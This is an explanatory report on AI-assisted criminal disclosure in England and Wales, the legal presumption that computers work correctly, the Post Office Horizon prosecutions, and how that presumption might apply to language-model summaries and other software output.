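# Presumed computer reliability and human checking of AI output in legal proceedings

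## How material reaches a criminal trial and where AI now reads it

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Police and prosecutors there are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, sort and summarise the material they build cases from, and ministers want them to use it more. A jury sees only a small part of that material. Under the duty of disclosure, the prosecution must give the defence any of the rest that might undermine the prosecution case or assist the defence.

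The duty took its present form after police and prosecutors repeatedly failed to reveal such material. According to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), those failures contributed to several well-documented miscarriages of justice and led to a Royal Commission and then the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996. Investigators and lawyers still work under that Act, along with a Code of Practice for investigators and the Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure.

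### From a seized phone to the jury

Suppose police arrest a man for assault and seize his phone. He says he acted in self-defence. A digital forensics unit first extracts data from the phone, copying it into a form that officers can search. The unit should take only what investigators need for reasonable lines of inquiry, so it does not normally copy everything. The wait can be long, and the Home Office says around 20,000 devices may be awaiting analysis at any time.

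Investigators then look for relevant items, and must follow lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect as well as towards him. An item is relevant if it appears to have some bearing on the offence, the suspect or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could have no impact on the case. Jonathan Fisher KC, the barrister who reviewed the disclosure regime for the government, advised against narrowing this broad test. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of his reasoning, the test encourages inexperienced officers to search widely, and a narrower one might lead them to leave important material behind.

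Say the investigators find threats that the suspect sent in the week before the fight. The prosecution will rely on those. The phone also holds a conversation in which the complainant threatened him first, and thousands of other messages among the same group of friends. If these are relevant but the prosecution does not plan to use them, they are unused material. A police disclosure officer, who in a small case may also be the investigator, must list them on either a non-sensitive schedule, which ordinarily goes to the defence, or a sensitive one, which does not. The rules allow the officer to give a generic description of a large quantity of similar items, which practitioners call block listing. Any item that might meet the disclosure test still needs its own entry, and the officer must draw it to the prosecutor's attention and certify having done so.

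Since 2020 the Guidelines have also listed categories of material that officers should treat as likely to meet the test. Lawyers call this a "rebuttable presumption" too, though it has nothing to do with computers. Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended abolishing it, subject to pilots. Ministers declined for now, saying that officers might overlook disclosable items without it.

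The prosecutor uses the schedule to decide what to inspect, so a poor description can hide an important item. In 2021 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) lost its prosecution of two former directors of Serco Geografix because of disclosure failings. According to HSF Kramer, Brian Altman KC suggested in his later review of the case that staff had identified disclosable items but had described them in the schedule with too little accuracy or detail for prosecuting counsel to recognise them. Altman also criticised the disclosure officers' inexperience and the lack of consistent quality checks.

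Next the prosecutor applies the test in section 3 of the Act, which requires the prosecution to disclose any material, not already disclosed, that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" its own case or of assisting the defendant's. The complainant's threats clearly meet this test because they support self-defence. The test is objective, so they meet it even if the prosecutor thinks them empty, and the government has agreed to state in the Guidelines that the test is objective. The prosecutor may withhold material that is neutral or that only harms the defendant, and a judge may allow the prosecution to withhold an item on public interest grounds. The prosecutor must keep the decision under review as the case develops.

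The defence now has the disclosed items and the non-sensitive schedule. In the Crown Court it serves a defence statement, which sets out the issues in dispute and helps the prosecutor see what else might matter. If the defence has reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution still holds disclosable material, it can ask the court to order disclosure under section 8 of the Act. Such a request is easier to make for messages on the defendant's own phone, because he may remember the conversation. His lawyers depend on the schedule for material he cannot remember, such as the contents of the complainant's phone or a company's server. Fisher considered giving defendants access to everything the prosecution holds, the "keys to the warehouse", but concluded that this would require substantial change to the criminal justice system and to data protection law.

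At trial, a witness produces the suspect's threats as an exhibit for the jury to read. The jury also reads the earlier conversation if the defence relies on it. The jury does not see the earlier work in which other people decided what to copy, what to treat as relevant, how to describe it and what to hand over.

### The volume of digital material

These steps date from a time when a case file often fitted into a single box. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a news story of 14 July 2026, Home Office officials put the average fraud case at over 4 million documents and said that some investigations hold more than 500,000 e-books' worth of data. HSF Kramer cites Fisher's figure of around 5 million documents for the average SFO case. The Home Office does not explain which fraud cases it averaged, but its figure is so close to the SFO's that it probably describes large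 investigations rather than, say, the misuse of one stolen bank card. Reading everything in a case of that size is not feasible. An officer who spent one minute on each of 4 million documents would need about 67,000 hours, which is more than thirty years of full-time work.

The Policing Productivity Review estimated that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and building case files for cases that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor, later assessed as requiring no further action. The figure excludes time spent on cases that went to court. The Home Office also said that officers now process and summarise by hand every file that could be relevant. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the Guidelines already provide for block listing and the Attorney General strengthened the advice on it in 2024.

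### What a language model does with a document

Many of the newer tools use a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting it from patterns in its training data. To summarise a document, the software gives the model an instruction and the document's text, split into words and fragments of words. The model calculates a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The summary is newly written, and nothing in this procedure checks each sentence against the document. A language model can also classify documents if the operator describes a category, such as messages that bear on self-defence, and asks for a label or a score. Other classifiers don't generate text. In technology-assisted review, which the SFO has been exploring, lawyers typically mark a sample of documents,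 the software uses their decisions to score the rest, and someone sets a cutoff score below which documents are left unread.

The software can produce different outputs from the same document on different runs. It usually picks each fragment at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely word, which affects the text that follows. An operator can set it to always pick the most likely fragment, but tiny rounding differences may still change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely. These differences can depend on how the provider's computers group their work. Rewording the instruction, updating the model or splitting a long document differently can have larger effects. Two runs over the suspect's phone might therefore describe the same conversation differently, or only one of them might mark a borderline message as relevant.

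### Where AI enters

The Home Office's two July publications describe most of these uses. The last comes from *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* (Hilborne, 2026), a news report on the government's later response to Leveson.

| Stage | What the software does | Who uses the output | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of extracted data | Picks out items that may be relevant or disclosable | Investigators and disclosure officers | Ministers promised to confirm in the Code that this is lawful |
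| Schedule of unused material | Drafts descriptions and summaries | Prosecutors and, for non-sensitive items, the defence | Ministers promised pilots |
| Redaction | Finds personal data to remove from documents | Police, then everyone who receives the documents | Most forces have tools for text |
| Prosecutor's review | Helps to sort large volumes of possibly disclosable items | Prosecutors | Ministers promised to confirm in the Code that this is lawful |
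| Preparation for court | Summarises cases and sorts them for early attention | Judges and court staff | A pilot is under way |
| Court hearings | Transcribes and translates | Everyone in the courtroom | Ministers accepted Leveson's recommendation |

In most of these rows, the AI output determines what somebody reads but never becomes evidence. AI output can also go before the jury. A prosecutor might exhibit a software-generated transcript or translation of a voice note on the suspect's phone. The defence can then compare the transcript with the recording, call its own translator and argue about any differences in open court.

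A sorting error leaves the defence with much less to challenge. If software ranks the complainant's threats as irrelevant and no officer opens them, they may never reach the schedule, and the defence receives no document to dispute. An AI-written schedule entry is an intermediate case, because both sides can read it but may do so instead of reading the conversation it describes.

The law firm Peters & Peters sees a pattern in the government's plans here, in which people still make the decisions but machines process more of the material those decisions are based on. The table fits that pattern. Software doesn't formally decide what to disclose in any of the rows, but in several it affects what the person deciding will have seen.

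### The July 2026 response and the change of government

The official policy on most of these uses comes from one document, *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime*, which answers two reviews. After the Serco case and others like it, ministers promised a review of disclosure in their 2023 Fraud Strategy. Fisher published the first part of that review on 20 March 2025, with 45 recommendations. He wanted to keep the 1996 framework and make it workable for digital material. Ministers said in a Home Office statement of 26 January, *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026), that they would reply in full by 20 May. Leveson published the second part of his review on 4 February, with ten more recommendations on disclosure. The joint reply came out in July, nearly eight weeks late.

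The response is a set of commitments and does not change any rules by itself. The firmest commitment is to amend the Code of Practice so that nobody has to review every item by hand. The news story of 14 July described this as "legislating to allow the use of AI". The response's wording is more modest and reads as a clarification that technology may lawfully assist while people remain responsible for the legal duties. Ministers also promised to pilot AI help with schedules, and accepted in principle that prosecutors should tell the defence more about the tools they use.

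Ministers also promised a protocol covering human oversight, testing and record-keeping. It would build on the Joint Operating Procedure for AI in investigations that police and the CPS already have, which the Home Office helped them develop. Ministers also promised a two-part forum on disclosure technology, with one part for police and other operational bodies and another that brings in judges and defence lawyers. The government has set aside £115 million over three years for AI and automation in policing, part of it for a national centre called PoliceAI. Officials expect the centre to free 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028.

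The government was more cautious about other proposals. It agreed only to explore a pilot of Fisher's Intensive Disclosure Regime, under which judges would closely supervise disclosure in the largest cases. It accepted the principle behind Leveson's proposal to let the defence suggest search terms for unused material, but left the details to the judiciary and the committee that writes the Criminal Procedure Rules. It rejected Fisher's plan to let prosecutors return a defendant's own data to him without scheduling it, partly because making full copies of devices would add to the extraction backlog.

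The government that made these commitments left office before the end of the month. The Institute for Government's *Key moments during Keir Starmer's premiership, July 2024–July 2026* (2026) ends in July, and the official web page for the news story now has a label attributing it to the Starmer government. Researchers at the House of Lords Library wrote that it is unclear how far Andy Burnham's government will pursue its predecessor's policy objectives.

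Early signs suggest continuity in policy on AI in criminal justice. On 12 October 2026 the new government published its response to Leveson's whole review and accepted most of his 180 recommendations, at least in principle. Hilborne reports that these included several on AI, including its use to help police process evidence and to improve CPS decision-making. Sarah Sackman, one of the three ministers who signed the foreword to the July document, was still courts minister. But the Ministry of Justice's press release for the October response, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), does not mention disclosure or give a date for amending the Code of Practice.

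## The presumption that a computer was working correctly

Ministers are planning for more software in the preparation of criminal cases, but the courts still apply a rule about computers that grew out of disputes over speedometers and traffic lights. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence on whether to change the rule, summarises it as meaning that the computer is always right unless someone can show that it is not, but the actual rule is narrower.

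### What the court presumes

A court presumes that "mechanical instruments were in order" at the time in question unless there is evidence to the contrary. This standard wording comes from Phipson, a textbook on the law of evidence, and the Divisional Court approved it in Castle v Cross in 1984. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, took "mechanical instruments" to include computers, and the government now states the rule in the same way. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until a party produces enough evidence against it.

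Many presumptions apply only once somebody has proved a starting fact. For example, a court will usually presume that a man is dead if his family have heard nothing from him for seven years. The presumption about computers requires very little proof. Once a party shows that a record came from a computer, the court presumes that the computer was working when it made the record. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the barrister Stephen Mason (2025) argued that this is too generous, and that the presumption properly covers only classes of instrument that judges already accept as generally trustworthy. That would exclude much modern software, since computer scientists do not accept that software in general is reliable.

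Suppose a shop accuses a cashier of theft because the till recorded £200 more in cash sales than the drawer contained. If there is no evidence of a fault, the court will presume that the till was working. This presumption does not prove that the cashier stole the money, because she may have given a customer too much change or a colleague may have taken it. The prosecution still has the legal burden, which means it must prove the theft to the required standard or lose on that charge.

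The cashier has only an evidential burden, the duty to produce enough evidence to raise a real question about whether the till was working properly. If she shows that the same till counted a sale twice the day before, the presumption should no longer apply. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the till was working properly on the day in question. A defendant who relied on a computer record and faced the same challenge would have to prove that the computer was working properly only on the balance of probabilities. Mason insists on the word "evidential" because requiring the cashier to prove that the till was faulty would shift part of the burden of proof onto a defendant.

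### From speedometers to section 69

The early cases concerned simple devices. Courts applied the presumption to a speedometer in Nicholas v Penny (1950) and to traffic lights in Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy (1964), and Castle v Cross was about a machine that measures alcohol in the breath. People can check devices like these in other ways. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), Ladkin, Littlewood and two other software engineers give the examples of a laboratory blood test for the driver and independent inspection of the mechanism that stops traffic lights from showing "proceed" in two conflicting directions.

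Parliament took a stricter approach to documents from computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a statement in such a document as evidence of a fact had to meet two main conditions:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
- The computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or any fault had not affected the production of the document or the accuracy of its contents.

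The party could do this with a written certificate or by calling a witness. If it failed, the court could not admit the document.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, made the conditions easy to meet. In R v Shephard, decided in December 1992, the prosecution relied on till rolls, and a store detective with no technical training vouched for the tills. Lord Griffiths held that the detective's evidence was enough. He thought that in the vast majority of cases, a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do could say that it was doing it properly. The next month, Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, wrote to the legal and computing press to warn that the law would now follow the dictum "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true".

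DPP v McKeown (1997) concerned a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock. The Lords held that its printout was admissible because the clock had not affected how the machine processed the breath reading. Lord Hoffmann said that section 69 had a modest purpose and did not require the prosecution to show that a statement was likely to be true, which was a matter for the magistrates or jury. He added that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly.

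Even so, some people who worked on computer evidence thought the section protected defendants. James Christie's study of the repeal, *The Law Commission and section 69* (2023), describes the case of Munden, a police officer who told his bank that money had gone missing from his account. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to obtain money by deception, and magistrates tried him in 1994. The case collapsed on appeal after the defence questioned the bank's computer records and the bank refused to supply evidence to support them. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, believed that many if not most defence victories on computer matters, including this one, had depended on section 69.

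### The Law Commission's case for repeal

*Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a Law Commission consultation paper, offered Parliament two options, keeping section 69 or repealing it and relying on the presumption. The Commission preferred repeal and recommended it in its final report in 1997.

Their argument began with a claim by Colin Tapper, an Oxford professor and a pioneer of computer law, that "most computer error is either immediately detectable" or comes from wrong data being entered. If he was right, section 69 addressed the wrong problem, because a witness could truthfully certify that a machine was working even though somebody had typed in the wrong figures.

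The commissioners also thought that complying with section 69 was too burdensome. Computer systems had become so complex that it was often impractical to examine one fully, and a party holding a document from somebody else's computer could not vouch for it. In one five-week trial in 1995, the court spent 15 to 20 hours hearing evidence on whether the prosecution had satisfied section 69. The consultation paper also warned of "smoke-screens", in which defence lawyers attack the fallibility of computers in general without addressing the record in front of the jury.

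Finally, they argued that a defendant with a real doubt could still raise it after repeal. They recognised that the defence might struggle to produce evidence about a machine whose workings it did not know, but said it could "take very little for the presumption to be rebutted" if a party could not be expected to produce more. They were satisfied that nobody would be convicted "merely because the defence had failed to adduce evidence of malfunction" that it had no means of getting.

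If serious faults are obvious and section 69 does nothing about bad data, then proof of correct operation gives defendants little protection for the effort it takes. This conclusion is much weaker if serious faults are often hidden.

David Ormerod, then a law lecturer at Nottingham, made what the commissioners called the most cogent argument on the other side. He cited a Privy Council ruling that courts will not presume facts that are central to an offence, and said the presumption might therefore not apply in cases where computer evidence was central. The commissioners were not persuaded, and reported that the vast majority of those who responded on the point agreed with them.

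They named five bodies that had found section 69 troublesome: the Inland Revenue, the Post Office, the CPS, BT and the Department of Trade and Industry. All five were more likely to present computer records in a criminal court than to have to dispute them. The Post Office (1995) sent two letters. In the first, in July, the head of its criminal law division called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order. In the second, in October, the Post Office explained that many sub-postmasters, who run local branches, now kept their accounts by computer. If it prosecuted one of them for theft or false accounting, the defendant was often the only person who could give the evidence section 69 required.

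Parliament accepted the recommendation and passed section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which came into effect in 2000. Section 60 provided only that section 69 "shall cease to have effect". The commissioners' assurance that a defendant would need to produce very little appeared only in their report, and Parliament left individual judges to honour it.

### Faults that users cannot see

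Tapper's remark is not enough to support the commissioners' conclusion. Christie found that in the article, Tapper was criticising the equivalent rule for civil cases as too lax, because it admitted computer records whether or not the person who supplied the data knew it to be true. In another article, which the commissioners also cited, Tapper described the position in criminal cases under section 69 as satisfactory. The remark could still be true, but the commissioners cited no other authority for it, and engineers have since given good reasons to think it false.

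Ladkin and colleagues start from the number of mistakes in ordinary software, which they give as faults per thousand lines of code, using figures from several earlier studies.

| Software | Faults per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Code as experienced developers first write it, on average | About 120 |
| The same, for the best 1% of developers | 11 |
| Commercial software | About 30 |
| Software for the Hercules C130J transport aircraft | About 23, of which 1.4 were critical to safety |
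| Safety-critical software that specialists regard as world class | About 1 |
| Software built with SPARK, a system that makes extensive use of mathematical checks | About 0.04 |

At the commercial rate, a program of a million lines would contain around 30,000 faults, most of which would have no effect on a given day. Each run uses only some of the program's instructions, so a fault in a rarely used part can go unnoticed for years until an unusual combination of entries and events causes the computer to run it. The user may then see a wrong figure that looks ordinary. Years of apparently good service therefore do not show that a particular kind of failure cannot happen.

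The engineers give several examples of faults that were hard to detect. Intel's Pentium processor made errors in some calculations, and none of its many users seems to have noticed until Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, compared the results from a new machine with those from his older ones. In another case, drivers reported that certain Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves. NASA specialists spent years of working time looking for a software fault that could explain this and found none. Michael Barr, a software engineer acting as an expert witness, later found one after about three years' work, although Toyota disputes that it caused the incidents.

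Hidden faults have also led to criminal charges. In 2012 a hospital in Wales found that its computer records did not match its nurses' notes on patients, and concluded that the nurses had invented the notes. Some of them stood trial in Cardiff. The trial collapsed when a technician from the equipment's manufacturer admitted that a problem with the computer records had caused the mismatch.

Christie adds that lawyers are much more likely to meet a programming error that stayed hidden long enough for somebody to take its results as fact than one that was easy to spot. Most errors may well be easy to spot, since programmers find and fix a great many soon after making them, but people don't go to trial over those.

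None of this makes every computer record doubtful. A count of faults does not give the chance that a particular record is wrong. The presumption applies in the same way to emails and spreadsheet figures, although Ladkin and colleagues accept that the chance of error depends on the kind of record. They find it hard to imagine a software error that would create a long and coherent chain of emails between two people, but a single figure calculated by a spreadsheet could easily be wrong.

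### The cost of proof and the chance to object

The engineers largely agree with the commissioners about the burden of a strict test. Ladkin and colleagues say it is practically impossible to prove that every operation of even a moderately complex system is correct, and they regard section 69 as unworkable for that reason. Such a test would also burden prosecutors in a very large number of cases. The Ministry of Justice notes that computer evidence is common in prosecutions for fraud, rape and driving offences.

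But a court can learn a lot about a system without proof that it is perfect. Any professional support team keeps a log of the errors users have reported and the repairs it has made. Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer, whose 1982 book the commissioners quoted, had proposed that the person in charge of a computer make a seven-part statement covering matters such as how the software was tested, who had updated it and how the printout was produced. An organisation could keep the first six parts on file and add the seventh when a case arose. Stephen Castell, the consultant whom the commissioners quoted on the impracticality of examining computers, wanted the government to consider repealing section 69. But he also wrote that repeal should not happen "in isolation" and called for a body to set standards for reliable systems. The commissioners followed his advice on repeal and did not mention the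 rest. Their evidence on cost was therefore a good argument against section 69 as drafted, but it gave little reason to leave the section unreplaced.

Repeal also did not remove the difficulty of vouching for somebody else's computer. The commissioners had thought it unreasonable to expect this of a party who merely held a document from the machine. After 2000 the defendant had to find something wrong with a machine he might never have seen and whose records he might struggle to obtain. Whether that was fair depended on how little evidence the courts would accept. In *Counsel*, the barristers' magazine, Mason agrees that the threshold is low in principle but writes that defendants have found it impossible to meet in practice.

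### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a branch accounting system built and run by Fujitsu, in the same year that Parliament repealed section 69. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable for it, and in many cases brought a private prosecution for theft or false accounting. The prosecution's case often rested on the inference that if money was missing, the sub-postmaster must have taken it.

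The inference failed if the shortfall existed only in the computer. One fault, which the experts called the receipts and payments mismatch bug, could arise when a sub-postmaster took certain legitimate steps to clear a discrepancy. The branch screen then showed that the accounts balanced, while Fujitsu's central system still recorded a discrepancy. Christie says the user had no way to detect this.

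Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Unlike many defendants, she was able to seriously challenge Horizon. Her lawyers called a computer expert, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison.

Nine years later a group of sub-postmasters won a civil case against the Post Office. In the case's Horizon Issues judgment, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. He and the experts on both sides had been able to examine Fujitsu's records, which included a log of known errors and a separate file on each reported problem and its repair. He listed 29 bugs, one of which produced "phantom transactions" that no one in the branch had made. The judgment also dealt with a "backdoor" through which people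 outside a branch could alter its data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent a group of Post Office convictions to the Court of Appeal in June 2020. The court quashed 39 of them, including Misra's, in R v Hamilton in April 2021. Many more appeals followed, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, an unusual step.

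Sources differ on how many people were convicted. Amy Elkington (2024), in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, puts the number at over 900 between 1999 and 2015. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts it at over 700 between 2000 and 2015. The lower figure probably covers only the cases that the Post Office prosecuted itself, since the CPS and others also brought charges based on Horizon data.

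### Whether the presumption caused the convictions

Many critics blame the presumption for the Post Office scandal. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Post Office lobbied for the change in the law and then used it to prosecute sub-postmasters without having to show that Horizon worked. Mason calls the presumption the cause of widespread injustice. Sarah Sackman, a minister, wrote in her foreword to the Ministry of Justice document that the scandal had starkly highlighted the presumption's limitations.

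The Post Office asked for the presumption in 1995, four years before Horizon arrived, and its complaint was about computers that sub-postmasters were already using. Its letters show that it wanted to make its prosecutions easier, but they are not evidence that it knew of a faulty system and wanted to protect it.

Elkington blames the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence rather than the presumption. Fujitsu had records of Horizon's faults, and the Post Office, as prosecutor, had a duty of disclosure. Had it met that duty, she argues, defendants could have challenged the data and the courts could have avoided the miscarriages of justice without any change to the presumption. She also doubts that section 69 would have protected any of the defendants, because after Shephard and McKeown the Post Office would have needed only a witness who could say that the terminals were working.

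The appeals support her argument about disclosure. According to Elkington, the Court of Appeal relied heavily in Hamilton on material that emerged only in the civil case, years after the trials. Misra's case also supports the argument. Misra's lawyers had made Horizon's reliability a live issue, which is all that the presumption requires of a defendant, and the prosecution had called a witness to defend the system. But her lawyers did not have Fujitsu's full record of the faults it knew about.

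There is much less direct evidence that the presumption decided any particular case. Mason acknowledges the technology lawyer Graham Smith's point that, outside road traffic law, there are few if any reported cases in which a party expressly relied on it. But Mason argues that the prosecuting barrister used it against Misra. The shortage of reported cases is also weaker evidence against the presumption's influence than it looks, because law reports mostly cover appeals and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. A lawyer advising a client on a plea would have known that the court would start by assuming that Horizon worked, and that the client had no evidence to rebut that assumption.

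The two explanations are also connected. A judge who presumes that a computer was working may see a request for its error logs as a fishing expedition. Mason says that judges often confuse the presumption with the rules on disclosure and refuse such requests on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. A defendant in that position cannot get the records without evidence of a fault, which only the records can provide. The commissioners had promised that courts would not let this happen.

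On the present record, the failure to disclose was a more direct cause of the wrongful convictions than the presumption was. Many defendants could have displaced the presumption if they had had Fujitsu's records, and the Post Office would then have had to prove that Horizon was working. The presumption made the failure to disclose easier to get away with, because the prosecution could start a case without asking Fujitsu about earlier faults in the system. Neither point excuses the people involved. David Allen Green's *Computer says guilty* (2023), a legal commentator's introduction to the presumption, warns that an account of the law should not reduce the culpability of the managers and lawyers at the Post Office or of the people at Fujitsu.

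It is harder to say what would have happened if section 69 had stayed in force. Elkington is right that the Lords had left it weak. But nearly three years after the Lords decided Shephard, the Post Office, which had more experience of such prosecutions than anyone, told the Law Commission that it might be unable to prove some cases solely because it could not satisfy the section. Perhaps its lawyers had not grasped how little the Lords now required, or perhaps they could not find even a witness like the store detective in Shephard for a branch where one person worked alone.

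Some earlier cases may help settle this. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and the Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls in those accounts, while section 69 was still law. Several of these convictions are now under appeal. In June 2026, Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing the appeals and that an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the Court of Appeal agrees, innocent people may have been convicted on faulty computer records even under the stricter rule. Much would depend on whether the prosecution had called anyone to vouch for Capture or had relied on guilty pleas, which made such evidence unnecessary.

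## Which AI outputs the presumption covers

The presumption of correct operation lets a court assume that a till was working, but not that the cashier typed in the right prices. In practice, people often conflate the claim that a computer was working with the claim that whatever it recorded is true. In Green's example, a court would accept a sub-postmaster's recorded shortfall as evidence of an actual shortfall unless he could rebut the presumption. Stephen Mason complained in Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* (2023) that the presumption "magics" computer output into truth. The difference between the two claims matters more for AI, because a language model can run without fault and still produce a false or incomplete summary.

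### Correct operation and true output

Ordinary systems can also produce false records while appearing to work. Mason told the Ministry of Justice that James Christie bought a fish supper at the Harbour Café in Girvan, Scotland, but his bank statement recorded the purchase at the Harbourside Café in Lynmouth, Devon, 450 miles away. The error could have given him a false alibi. It might have arisen in the café's till, at the bank or the card company, or in the connection between two systems that each worked well alone. Mason points out that an expert could examine almost the whole chain and truthfully report that it was working.

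The meaning of "working correctly" is also not obvious. The sensible standard is whether the system does what it is for. A computer usually runs a faulty program exactly as written, as Horizon often did when it produced a false shortfall, but nobody now defends Horizon's figures by saying it was working correctly in that sense. An accounting system is for calculating balances that follow from the transactions. Anyone who has all the transactions can work out the right balance and compare it with the computer's.

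A language model that summarises messages has no such clear standard. A court might ask only whether the software ran as built, meaning that it received the whole conversation and completed its calculations without crashing. That would nearly always be true, and would reveal very little about the summary. A model that runs perfectly can still produce a hallucination, which is a statement the source does not support, or an omission error, which leaves out something the reader needed.

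A court might instead ask how often the tool gets its summaries right. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), legal academics who mostly work on a research project about AI in criminal justice, take roughly this view of machine learning in general. They argue that the operation of such systems "may only be understood in terms of statistical accuracy". But a tool that produces a sound summary 95 times out of 100 is still performing to its usual standard when it produces the five unsound ones. The court would need to see the test results and know whether the test documents resembled the ones in the case, and a presumption doesn't provide that information.

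The prosecutor needs something more demanding, an accurate summary of this particular conversation that leaves out nothing important. Examining the software cannot establish that. Someone who knows what the summary is for has to compare it with the messages. An officer tracing a stolen car may not need to know about threats between two friends, but leaving them out could be disastrous in an assault case. If courts presumed that a summary was correct in this sense, they would be presuming that its contents were true, which the presumption is not supposed to cover.

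It is unsettled whether the existing presumption applies to language models. Lawal and colleagues think that if a police report written by a language model reached court, the court could assume that the model had functioned correctly. Mason thinks the presumption covers only instruments that judges already trust, which would exclude language models. As of April 2025, Lawal and colleagues knew of no UK case in which anyone had questioned the reliability of the probabilistic systems that police use. They also quote guidance to litigants from the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, that the output of generative AI "is not presumed to be correct". That guidance concerns the preparation of court documents and is not a rule of evidence, but the English courts could adopt the same starting point.

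### Recorded, calculated, inferred and generated output

The value of the presumption depends on what the software contributed to the output. Software may do any of four things:

- **Record:** it stores or transmits something that came from outside, such as a person's words.
- **Calculate:** it applies fixed rules to its inputs, so that the same inputs should always give the same answer.
- **Infer:** it uses patterns in earlier data to estimate something that it cannot observe, such as whether two photographs show the same person.
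- **Generate:** it composes new content, such as a paragraph of text.

| Output | What the software did | What correct operation would mean | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text message | Recorded | The text matches what the sender typed | The sender lied, or somebody else had the phone |
| Breath-test reading | Calculated, from a physical measurement | The reading matches the alcohol in the sample | Alcohol left in the mouth affected the sample |
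| Accounting balance | Calculated | The balance follows from the transactions | Somebody entered a wrong amount |
| Face-match score | Inferred | The software performs as well as it did in testing | Two different people look alike |
| AI summary of a chat | Generated | No agreed standard | It omits a threat or attributes it to the wrong person |

The presumption is most useful for text messages and breath tests. A phone adds nothing to the words of a message, so the parties are more likely to argue about who sent it and what the sender meant than about whether the phone worked properly. A breath-testing machine converts an electrochemical or infrared measurement into a number, but a technician can check its reading by testing a sample of known alcohol concentration.

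An accounting balance has a single correct value, though finding it may require records that only the system's owner has. Software that follows fixed rules can still be complex, as the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system was.

Face-matching software can work correctly and still report false matches. Suppose police compare a picture from a security camera with 100,000 custody photographs, using software that wrongly reports a match for one in every 10,000 pairs of different people. The search will produce about ten false matches on average. If the offender is also in the collection and the software finds him, the police will have a list of about eleven people, about ten of them innocent. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to real searches. To decide how much a match is worth, a court needs the error rate, the size of the collection and the other evidence against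 the person.

The summary is even harder to assess because it contains many claims. It may give the right names and dates but reverse who threatened whom, and no single score describes that mixture. The four kinds of output can also appear in one document, so a court that asks only whether the document is reliable is combining four different questions. A report on a seized phone, for example, might contain stored messages, a calculated total of calls, a label suggesting that a photograph shows a knife, and a written overview.

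### Hearsay and machine evidence

The Criminal Justice Act 2003 treats people's statements differently from machine output. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party relies on to prove that what it states is true. The law restricts hearsay mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker. The Act defines a statement as a representation of fact or opinion made by a person, so a breath-test reading is not hearsay. A party can present the reading as direct evidence from the machine and rely on the presumption.

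Whether a message between people is hearsay depends on what it is used to prove. In an assault case, the defence might rely on a message in which the complainant threatened the defendant. The threat is relevant because the complainant made it, whether or not he meant it, so the message is not hearsay. But if the complainant later wrote to a friend, "I hit him first", and the defence wanted to use this to prove that he had, the message would be hearsay and would need to fall within one of the Act's exceptions.

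Section 117, the exception for business and other documents, would allow a party to use a hospital record of an injury, for example, without calling the nurse who examined it. Somebody must have created or received the document in the course of work. The person who supplied the information must have had personal knowledge of it, or the court must be able to suppose that they did. Anyone who passed the information on must also have received it in the course of work.

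The conditions are usually stricter for a statement prepared for a criminal investigation or trial. The party must show that the person who supplied the information either cannot give evidence, for a reason such as death or illness, or cannot reasonably be expected to remember the matter. The court can also exclude a document if its reliability is doubtful because of its contents, the source of its information or how it was created.

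Under section 129, if a representation of fact comes from something other than a person but its accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, a party who wants to use it to prove that fact must prove that the information was accurate. For example, if a cashier types £50 instead of £5, the till will add the day's sales correctly but produce a wrong total. The section therefore addresses the data-entry errors that the Law Commission had thought section 69 missed, but not programs that mishandle accurate entries. It also does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device "has been properly set or calibrated".

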